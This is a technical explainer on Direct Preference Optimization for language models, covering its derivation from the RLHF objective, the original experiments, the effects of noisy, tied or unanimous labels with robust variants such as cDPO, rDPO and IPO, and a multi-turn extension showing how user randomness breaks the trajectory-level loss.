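# Extending Direct Preference Optimization to multi-turn dialogue, coding and open-ended generation: open questions

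## What does DPO do, and on what tasks was it first shown to work?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF needs a second model to score answers and a training loop in which the language model keeps writing new ones. DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, much like ordinary supervised learning.

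Six researchers at Stanford University first tested DPO on film reviews, summaries of forum posts and single replies to a user. Other developers want to use it for multi-turn conversations, code that must run correctly and writing that has no right answer. These tasks differ from the original ones in ways that affect both the method's mathematics and its data.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

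A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer $y$ gives the probability of that answer given a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. When researchers treat the model as a probability distribution over answers, they call it a policy.

A developer usually trains a model on a very large body of text first, then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then trains it on preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two answers, and a labeller has marked one answer as chosen, $y_w$, and the other as rejected, $y_l$. Rafailov and colleagues point out that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, since a person can pick the better of two summaries without being able to write a good one.

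Learning from choices requires some assumption about how people make them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the gap between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

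Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these chances. Comparisons can therefore show the difference between the scores of two answers to a prompt but not the level of those scores, and DPO makes use of this limit.

### The older method in two stages

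In RLHF, a developer first trains a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number, the score $r(x,y)$. It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one small layer added. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the preference pairs, which pushes the score of the chosen answer $y_w$ above that of the rejected answer $y_l$.

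The developer then trains the policy to write answers that score well, under a constraint:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from it, and beta sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could drift into text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or keep repeating a few high-scoring answers.

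The standard algorithm for this stage is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It samples answers from the current policy, scores them, raises the probability of those that did better than expected and limits the size of each update. A separate network, the critic, estimates the expected score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the critic and calculates the baseline from the scores of a group of answers. PPO takes either a lot of money or a lot of time. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts four models in memory at once for classic RLHF and two for DPO.

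### From the constrained objective to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. The KL term is itself an average over the policy's answers, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so both terms fit inside one average. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

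The denominator is the reference model's probability for the answer, scaled up when the reward is high. If these scaled values summed to one over all answers, the whole expression would be a KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. They do not sum to one, so the derivation divides them by their total:

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

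This normalising term depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward. It does not depend on the policy under training, so bringing it in adds only a constant to the objective and leaves the solution where it was. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Researchers knew this formula before DPO but found it hard to use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

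$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. The chosen answer contributes $+\beta \log Z(x)$ and the rejected answer contributes $-\beta \log Z(x)$. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so these are the same number and they cancel. What remains contains nothing except probabilities that the two models can compute directly. Replacing the ideal policy by the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss for one pair:

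$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each logarithm is a log-ratio, and beta times the log-ratio is the answer's implicit reward. The loss is the same as the reward model's, with the policy in place of the reward model, hence the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this substitution loses no generality. As long as the reference model gives every answer some probability, any reward function has an equivalent of this form, differing only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

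If the two answers came from different prompts, $x$ and $x'$, the $\log Z$ terms would not cancel. The loss would still contain $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log Z(x')$, which nobody could compute.

### What the loss fixes and what it leaves free

If beta is 0.1, the paper's default, and after some training the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected answer has one of −3, their implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, a margin of 0.5. The model's implied probability that a person prefers the chosen answer is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, and the loss is $-\log 0.62 = 0.47$.

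| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Preference probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| −2 | −7 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |

The top row is the start of training, when the policy and reference are the same model. The two middle rows have the same loss because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected log-ratios, which is 5 in both rows. But they describe very different models. With log-ratios of +2 and −3, the policy has become about seven times as likely as the reference to write the chosen answer. With −2 and −7, it has become about one-seventh as likely to write it, and the rejected answer's probability has fallen even further.

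In practice, DPO can widen the margin between chosen and rejected answers while the log-probability of the chosen answers falls. Lambert (2025) describes this as one of the method's core issues in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and his *Lecture 6* gives Olmo 1B, a small open model, as an example. The lost probability must shift to other answers, which may appear nowhere in the training data. Lambert says it is not well known how much harm this does.

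Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of beta times $\sigma$(rejected reward − chosen reward). This weight is larger when the model has the order wrong. The sigmoid factor is 0.38 for the pair with a margin of +0.5 and 0.62 for the wrongly ordered pair in the bottom row. The factor matters because unlikelihood training, a cruder method that raises one probability and lowers the other without it, produced summaries that degenerated into repeating the word "when".

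The larger beta is, the closer the policy stays to the reference model. A small beta makes over-optimisation possible.

DPO needs preference pairs, which many developers lack. A thumbs-up button, for instance, collects ratings of single answers. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a related method, learns from answers marked good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *KTO* that it matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when they made its data by splitting each preference pair into two separate examples.

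### The experiments of 2023

The sentiment experiment tested DPO as an optimiser. Rafailov and colleagues gave GPT-2-large the first 2 to 8 tokens of an IMDb film review to continue in a positive tone, and used an existing sentiment classifier as the true reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and ranked them with the classifier, which gave six preference pairs per opening. They then did 22 training runs across several methods and settings, and plotted average reward against KL divergence from the reference model.

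DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating PPO even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores. Since both methods optimise the same objective, this is evidence that DPO does so more efficiently. It provides little evidence about human preferences, because the classifier's labels were perfectly consistent, unlike any person's.

Summarization was the first task to use human preferences. The prompts were Reddit posts, and the preference pairs came from an earlier study in which people had compared summaries. All methods started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and was the largest model in the paper. The authors measured quality with an LLM judge, asking the language model GPT-4 which of two summaries was better. Against summaries written by people, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature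 of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. At high temperatures, PPO did no better than the untrained model, while DPO's performance dropped much less. DPO achieved these results even though the authors had barely tuned beta.

Rafailov et al. also checked GPT-4's judgments against human ones. Twenty-five volunteers, mostly Stanford students, compared summaries from three systems with summaries from PPO at temperature 0. GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, first with instructions simply to choose the better summary, then with instructions to consider concision as well.

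| Win rate against PPO at temperature 0 | DPO | Supervised fine-tuning only | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple instruction | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-4, concise instruction | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Human volunteers | 58% | 43% | 17% |

DPO loses to PPO when GPT-4 judges with the simple instruction and wins with the concise one. The DPO paper reports that GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and it uses the concise instruction for its main results because those judgments were closer to the volunteers'. On the DPO comparison, GPT-4 agreed with a volunteer about as often as two volunteers agreed with each other (67% to 70%, depending on the instruction, compared with 65%). The volunteers preferred DPO's summaries in 58% of about 150 pairs, which is a modest lead but points the same way as the main result.

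To test whether the training carried over to new material, the team ran the same two models on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons, and PPO's did so in 26%. Both models did much worse than on the original material, but DPO stayed ahead of PPO.

The dialogue experiment is the closest to how a modern chatbot is used, and the least conclusive. The data were 170,000 conversations released by the AI company Anthropic, each ending in two replies, with the one a person preferred labelled. The authors trained Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and tested it only on conversations with a single exchange. Of the methods that needed little enough computation to be practical, only DPO produced replies that GPT-4 chose over the human-preferred ones in the dataset. It did about as well as Best of 128, a computation-heavy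 procedure that samples 128 replies and keeps the one a reward model scores highest.

This comparison had no useful PPO baseline. The authors could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the base Pythia model, so they used Best of 128 as a rough proxy for what PPO might achieve. GPT-4, which judged the responses, also made an error on a prompt asking for 7 plus 2. The DPO model answered nine and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method", but GPT-4 judged the dataset's preferred reply, 11, to be the accurate answer.

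### Questions left open, and the assumptions behind them

Rafailov and colleagues ended by asking whether DPO would generalise to unfamiliar prompts as well as a policy trained with an explicit reward model, and whether a DPO model could label new data for its own training. Performance in the dialogue experiment dipped slightly late in training, and they wondered whether this was over-optimisation, in which the implicit reward keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving. They had not tested models larger than 6 billion parameters, and they wanted better ways to prompt an LLM judge.

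The effect of model size is only partly understood. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models of up to 30 billion parameters on a mixture of dialogue data and found that preference training brought virtually no gain over supervised fine-tuning up to 7 billion parameters, but clear gains above that. This doesn't fit well with the 2023 result at 2.8 billion parameters, though the data and baselines differed. Several developers of open models, including NVIDIA, used DPO or a close variant in 2025. Lambert judges that DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one.

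The original tasks also fit the method's assumptions fairly well. The model answered each prompt in a single turn, so $Z(x)$ cancelled when two answers to the same prompt were compared. In a conversation, the user responds to what the model wrote, so two versions of the same dialogue soon have different histories. Whether the derivation still holds over several turns has to be argued separately.

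Preferences also had to be stable. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one score, whoever is judging, so it cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that treating annotators as uniform skews a model towards majority taste. The assumption of a single score holds by construction when a sentiment classifier does the judging, but it is doubtful for short stories. Mistaken or tied labels add further noise.

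In the standard recipe, both answers come from the reference model. When Rafailov and colleagues had to use answers from another model, as in the dialogue experiment, they first fine-tuned their own model on the chosen answers to bring it closer to the model that wrote them. Solutions from a stronger programmer or stories by professional authors differ more from what a model would write unaided, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether DPO needs fresh samples from the model being trained.

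The remaining difference is length. An answer's log-ratio is a sum over all its tokens, and a single label applies to the whole answer. This is tolerable for a two-sentence summary, but Xiao and colleagues note that if a long chain of reasoning contains one mistake, DPO penalises the entire output, including the correct steps. They recommend DPO for well-defined tasks with clear preferences, and classic RLHF for open-ended work, long tasks and complex reasoning. That rule would exclude DPO from most long conversations, hard programming problems and fiction.

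## What do noisy, tied or certain labels do to DPO?

The DPO loss treats each preference label as a draw from a probability. If people prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, the average loss over many labels for that pair is

$$-p\,\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

where $m$ is the margin, the implicit reward of A minus that of B. This is lowest when $\sigma(m) = p$, which means that DPO aims for a margin of

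$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the preference. It is 0 when people split evenly, 2.20 when 90% prefer A, and infinite when everybody does.

### Random flips

Suppose 90% of people prefer A, and data entry errors swap 20% of the labels at random. A wins when a label for A is kept (0.9 × 0.8) or a label for B is swapped (0.1 × 0.2), which adds up to 74%. The log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05, so DPO trains the model toward less than half the correct margin.

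The swapped labels have this much effect because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model orders wrongly. At a margin of 2.20, a label for A has a weight of 0.10 and a label for B 0.90. The 26% of labels that favour B therefore outweigh the 74% that favour A, and the margin shrinks until the two balance at 1.05.

If labels are flipped at random with probability $\varepsilon$, an answer with a true preference probability of $p$ is labeled the winner with probability $\tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)(p - \tfrac12)$. Below 50% noise, the better answer still wins more often than it loses, so DPO gets the order right if it has enough data. At 50%, the labels contain no information about which answer is better.

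Noise on this scale is common. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies in which 20% to 40% of preference labels were noisy, whether people or language models did the labelling. It also cites a result in which 10% more noise cut DPO's win rate by 30%.

### Near-ties

If 52% of people prefer A, the right margin is 0.08. But a labeller who has to choose still records a win, and the loss on that label keeps falling as the margin widens. The model can widen it only through incidental differences between the two answers, such as a greeting or a synonym. Over thousands of near-ties, the effects of these differences mostly cancel out, unless labellers break ties consistently, for example by picking the longer answer.

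Many developers discard near-ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. For Chinese-to-English translation, they had a 7-billion-parameter model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the results with an automatic metric. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair, counting the slightly better one as the winner.

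Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations worse at nearly every distance from the reference model, and the same happened in a summarization task. Margins on the tied pairs barely grew during training, so in this case the model learned few of the accidental differences between tied responses. But the ties kept the margins on the clear pairs smaller.

Leaving ties out had a different drawback. The table shows results on unseen translation pairs for models trained with a beta of 0.1 (margins are means, plus or minus one standard deviation).

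| Training | Margin, clear pairs | Margin, tied pairs | Clear pairs recognised | Ties recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, ties added | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Tie-aware DPO, ties added | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 74.5% | 71.7% |

The model trained only on clear pairs gave tied pairs an average margin near zero, but the margins varied very widely. For most ties, it assigned a probability near 1 to one of the two answers being better.

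The tie-aware version in the bottom row replaces the Bradley-Terry model with one that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. It assumes that judges cannot perceive a difference smaller than some threshold $\alpha$:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(m-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(m-\alpha)\,\sigma(-m-\alpha)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the labelled outcome, so a tie pulls the margin towards zero. Chen and colleagues set $e^{\alpha}$ to 3, which makes two equally good answers tie half the time. They also tried a 1970 model by Davidson, in which the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning. Both versions matched the quality of DPO trained only on clear pairs, and stayed closer to the reference model. Both require someone to label the ties. *DPO-PRO* instead uses uncertainty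 about the preferences, and amounts to DPO with a penalty on overconfidence where the preference signal is weak.

### Labels that never disagree

When everyone prefers A, a wider margin always lowers the loss, which is 0.007 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. The exact solution is therefore a policy that never produces B, whatever the value of beta. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the pull towards the reference model weakens as preferences approach certainty.

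A pair's labels can be unanimous even when people disagree about it. If 80% of people prefer A and three of them label the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose A. If only one person labels it, the pair always looks unanimous. If that one label is flipped, the wrong answer appears certain to be preferred, and a large enough model can memorise the error. The averaging that brought the margin to 1.05 in the earlier example only happens when the model sees many labels for the same pair or for similar ones.

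Classic RLHF has some protection against this. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that its reward model usually underfits the data, so the scores stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO lacks that protection because it trains no separate reward model, although stopping training early can replace some of it.

Their own repair is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). It maximises the probability that the policy's answer beats one drawn from the data, again with a KL penalty, where DPO in effect maximises the log-odds. Written with the same margin as before, and leaving out a constant factor, its loss for one pair is

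$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(m - \tfrac12\right)^2$$

The loss rises again once the margin passes one half. With beta at 0.1, that corresponds to a gap of 5 between the two log-ratios. If many people label a single pair, the two methods aim for these margins:

| Share preferring A | DPO margin | IPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 74% | 1.05 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
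| 100% | no limit | 0.50 |

IPO does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, and beta still has an effect when the labels are unanimous. Suppose the reference model gives two answers, A and B, equal probability, and the labels always prefer A. A model trained with DPO eventually produces A every time, whatever the beta. A model trained with IPO produces A 99% of the time at a beta of 0.1, 62% at 1 and 51% at 10.

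DPO and IPO can also rank different answers highest. Gheshlaghi Azar et al. built a set of four answers with partly circular preferences. At a beta of 0.1, DPO's top answer beat one rival 99% of the time but lost to the other two 75% of the time, while IPO's top answer beat each of its rivals 75% of the time. The 99% win rate outweighed the two losses in DPO because log-odds grow quickly near certainty.

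These were toy problems with a handful of possible answers and no language model. The evidence from language models is mixed. In *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), which used small arithmetic puzzles, IPO's accuracy hardly changed with beta, while DPO needed a large beta to avoid overfitting. But *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that training on Anthropic's dialogue data with either method significantly lowered scores on tests of common sense and mathematics. IPO limits the margin between the two answers in a pair but, like DPO, does not determine what happens to the probabilities of the model's other possible answers.

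Raising DPO's beta can prevent overfitting, but *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) shows that a beta large enough to do so also biases the result. It proposes a method based on the chi-squared divergence that can use a smaller beta. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) brings back an explicit reward model and trains the policy to match it. That reward model is also trained on noisy labels, so a more cautious version optimises for the worst case over a family of plausible reward models.

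### Smoothing the labels or correcting them

Two other repairs deal with flips directly. Write $L(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair, with $m$ now the margin of the answer labelled as chosen. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's authors, proposed in 2023, applies label smoothing. It treats every label as if it had a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong:

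$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) + \varepsilon\,L(-m)$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the sign of the second term and rescale the whole. They call the result robust DPO (rDPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) - \varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. In the example with a 90% preference and 20% flips, rDPO corrects the observed 74% to 90% and recovers the correct margin of 2.20. cDPO smooths the 74% down to 64%, which gives a target margin of 0.59, further from the correct value than plain DPO's 1.05.

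cDPO does limit the model's confidence. The weight of a pair in training (leaving out the factor of beta) is $\sigma(-m)$ under DPO, $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$ under cDPO and $\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ under rDPO. If a pair appears once in the data and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, cDPO stops increasing the margin at 1.39. Under rDPO the weight never drops below 0.33, so the loss falls without limit as the margin grows. rDPO's correction for random flips therefore worsens the problem of certain labels, unless something else restrains the model.

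Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that, for a simplified class of policies, rDPO at noise rate $\varepsilon$ needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as DPO would need with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as much at 20% noise and 25 times as much at 40%.

Their main experiment repeated the film-review task from the original DPO paper with 10,000 training pairs, and swapped 40% of the labels at random. A sentiment classifier scored the finished reviews:

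| Method | Mean reward after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |

cDPO and IPO both did worse than plain DPO, which fits the arithmetic: at 40% noise the labels contain little signal, and limiting the margin weakens it further. The test suited rDPO well, however. The flips were independent and equally likely for every pair, exactly as the method assumes, and its derivation takes the flip rate as known. With real labels a developer has to tune the rate by cross-validation.

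The gaps were smaller on Anthropic's dialogue data, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1. For Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved the win rate over supervised fine-tuning alone by 51%, DPO by 46% and cDPO by 39%.

Noise can also be in the answers. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) mixed weak answers into the fine-tuning data used before DPO and left the preference data unchanged. The resulting model received less reward than one fine-tuned without them, until both had moved far from the reference model.

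### How much random noise can DPO tolerate?

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) report that DPO can tolerate a lot of label noise if the good and bad cases are easy to tell apart. Their theorem bounds the share of new pairs that a model trained with DPO, IPO or a related method called SLiC puts in the wrong order. It applies after a limited number of training steps, which is closer to practice than assuming that training runs until the loss stops falling.

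This share stays near zero until the noise rate $\varepsilon$ comes within a margin of one half that shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log N / N}$ for $N$ examples. The data required grows at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\gamma$ measures how tightly the model's internal representations of similar examples cluster. Close to 50% noise, the error rises almost linearly towards one half.

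To check this, Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on sets of statements that Anthropic wrote to test models for particular behaviours. They chose these sets because their labels are cleaner than those of Anthropic's dialogue data, where earlier work estimated label noise at 25% to 30%. They then flipped 0% to 50% of the labels, in steps of 5 percentage points, and averaged ten runs at each level.

One set concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other a willingness to make acausal trades (bargains struck without any communication). The model's representations of positive and negative examples were 5.1 units apart for the first behaviour and 18.3 for the second. Accuracy on the acausal-trade set stayed stable up to a higher noise rate, while accuracy on the safety set soon began to fall steadily. This pattern held for all three losses and across models. An instruction-tuned Llama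 separated the examples most widely and was the most robust to noise, while a smaller 3-billion-parameter model separated them least and was the least robust.

Im and Li also modelled uncertain judgment, where a wrong label is most likely when the two answers are close in quality. The results were similar.

Im and Li's findings look much more reassuring than the 30% drop in win rate that *ROPO* cites, partly because the two papers report different measures. Im and Li count a pair as correct if its margin has the right sign, and a fall from 2.20 to 1.05 doesn't change the sign. A win rate measures the quality of the text a model writes, which can get worse while the ordering stays right. The theorem also assumes that each answer is a single token. An essay or a program can be slightly better or worse in many more ways, and the model's representations may not separate the good ones from the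 bad.

### Errors, biases and disagreements

More data can compensate for random errors, at the rates given above, but not for systematic bias. If labellers choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, DPO's target margin is 0.41 in favour of the longer answer, and a million more labels would only make the estimate of that margin more precise. A software test that rejects every correct solution of a certain kind also introduces a systematic bias.

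In natural data the two are hard to separate. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, used Anthropic's dialogue data without adding noise to the human labels. They trained ten language models to predict which reply a person had preferred, and none reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they also gave the models the reply's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal, the best score rose to 0.84.

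So some of the apparent noise was predictable, unlike random flips. The result can't show whether people were right to care about those features. It also comes from reward models, which were trained with the same form of loss as DPO, but the effect on a DPO-trained policy remains untested here. *RE-PO* (ICLR 2026) lists other sources of natural noise, including inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise and low-effort or hostile labellers. Its method estimates how likely each label is to be correct, rather than assuming that all labels are equally reliable.

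Labels can also differ because people really disagree, in which case nobody has made a mistake. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the preference probability as an average over people, so a value of 70% may mean that everyone leans slightly towards A or that seven people in ten firmly prefer it. DPO's target margin is the same in both cases. More labels would make the 70% estimate more accurate, but they wouldn't settle what the model should write for the other three people. This matters most for fiction and other work judged by taste.

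Noise corrections can make this worse. If opinion really is split 70 to 30 and a developer uses rDPO with a flip rate of 20%, the method treats some of the minority's labels as errors and fits an 83% preference for the majority's choice. Methods that model groups of people avoid this. Liu, Fang and colleagues describe one, MinMax-DPO, which chooses the policy that minimizes the largest regret across subgroups.

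## Does the derivation of DPO still hold over several turns?

DPO's derivation still holds over several turns if everything outside the model always gives the same response to the same input, as a calculator does. When a person replies, the derivation leaves an extra term for the randomness in their replies, and the DPO loss does not include this term.

### States, replies and outside responses

A conversation starts from a prompt, $s_1$. At turn $h$ the model receives the state $s_h$, which is everything written so far, and writes a reply $a_h$. It then gets an outside response $o_h$, such as a user's message or a program's output. The next state, $s_{h+1}$, is $s_h$ followed by $a_h$ and $o_h$. The conversation ends after $H$ turns, and the full conversation is called a trajectory, $\tau$. Researchers call this structure a Markov decision process.

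The trajectory earns a total reward $u(\tau)$, and the Bradley-Terry model converts the gap between two totals into a preference. The objective is the same as before, with a KL penalty at each turn:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[u(\tau) - \beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_h)\big)\right]$$

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) solves this backwards from the last turn. No turns follow it, so the problem there is the single-turn one with the whole history as its prompt. The best policy is again the reference model's probabilities multiplied by $e^{u/\beta}$ and divided by a normalising term $Z(s_H)$. The value of the state, $V(s_H) = \beta \log Z(s_H)$, is the best policy's expected reward from there, minus penalties.

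One turn earlier, the model does not know which state its reply will lead to. The right score for a reply is therefore the average value of the states that may follow:

$$Q(s_h, a_h) = \mathbb{E}_{o_h}\big[V(s_{h+1})\big]$$

At the last turn, $Q$ is simply the reward $u$. The best policy at every turn has the familiar form, with $Q$ in place of the reward:

$$\pi^*(a_h \mid s_h) = \frac{1}{Z(s_h)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)\,e^{Q(s_h,a_h)/\beta}, \qquad V(s_h) = \beta \log Z(s_h)$$

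Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)} = Q(s_h, a_h) - V(s_h)$$

So the implicit reward of a reply measures how much better it is than the state already promised.

The reward can now be traced back from the end. At the last turn, $u$ equals the implicit reward of the final reply plus $V(s_H)$. That value differs only by chance from its average, $Q(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1})$, which in turn equals the implicit reward of the previous reply plus $V(s_{H-1})$. Repeating the step back to the first turn gives the multi-turn identity:

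$$u(\tau) = \beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)} + V(s_1) + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\Big(V(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}_{o_h}\big[V(s_{h+1})\big]\Big)$$

The first term adds up the implicit rewards of the model's own turns. The second, $V(s_1)$, depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two trajectories share a prompt, just as $\log Z(x)$ did for single answers. The final sum is the luck term, which measures how much the value of the state the conversation reached at each turn differs from the average value of the states it could have reached.

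If the history fully determines the outside response, only one next state is possible and the luck term is zero. Most code execution is like this, since the same program in the same environment prints the same output unless it draws random numbers or reads a live web page. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same assumption for coding agents.

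In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) had already derived the identity for the case where the model's choices alone determine what comes next, treating each token of a single answer as a turn. Nothing responds between tokens, so ordinary DPO is an exact method for a long series of small decisions. They saw this as a sign that DPO could work for multi-turn interactions. But Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) object in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that a true multi-turn method must also handle the tokens the human writes between the model's turns, which the model cannot control.

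### When the user's reply decides the outcome

Suppose a user reports a fault with a laptop. The model can ask for an error log (reply A) or give general advice (reply B). After reply A, a quarter of users find the log, and their conversations get a reward of 4. The others give up, and their conversations get 0. Reply B always gets 0.8. The reference model gives both replies equal probability, and beta is 1.

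Reply A earns 1.0 on average, so it is the better choice. The best policy under the training objective picks it with probability $\sigma(1.0 - 0.8)$, or 55%. The identity accounts for each outcome as follows:

| Outcome | Implicit reward | Starting value | Luck | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, user finds the log | 0.095 | 0.905 | +3 | 4 |
| A, user gives up | 0.095 | 0.905 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −0.105 | 0.905 | 0 | 0.8 |

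Suppose labellers compare finished conversations. A beats B with probability $\sigma(3.2)$, or 96%, when the user has found the log, and $\sigma(-0.8)$, or 31%, when the user has given up. Overall, A wins $0.25 \times 0.96 + 0.75 \times 0.31$, or about 47%, of comparisons. DPO applied to whole trajectories leaves out the luck term and fits this win rate, so it trains a policy that picks A 47% of the time and favours B.

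The error arises because a preference label records which conversation won but not by how much. If the lucky outcome were worth 400 instead of 4, A would average 100 and still win only 48% of comparisons. More data would not correct the error. Luck can reverse the sign of DPO's margin, whereas random label flips at a rate below 50% only shrink it.

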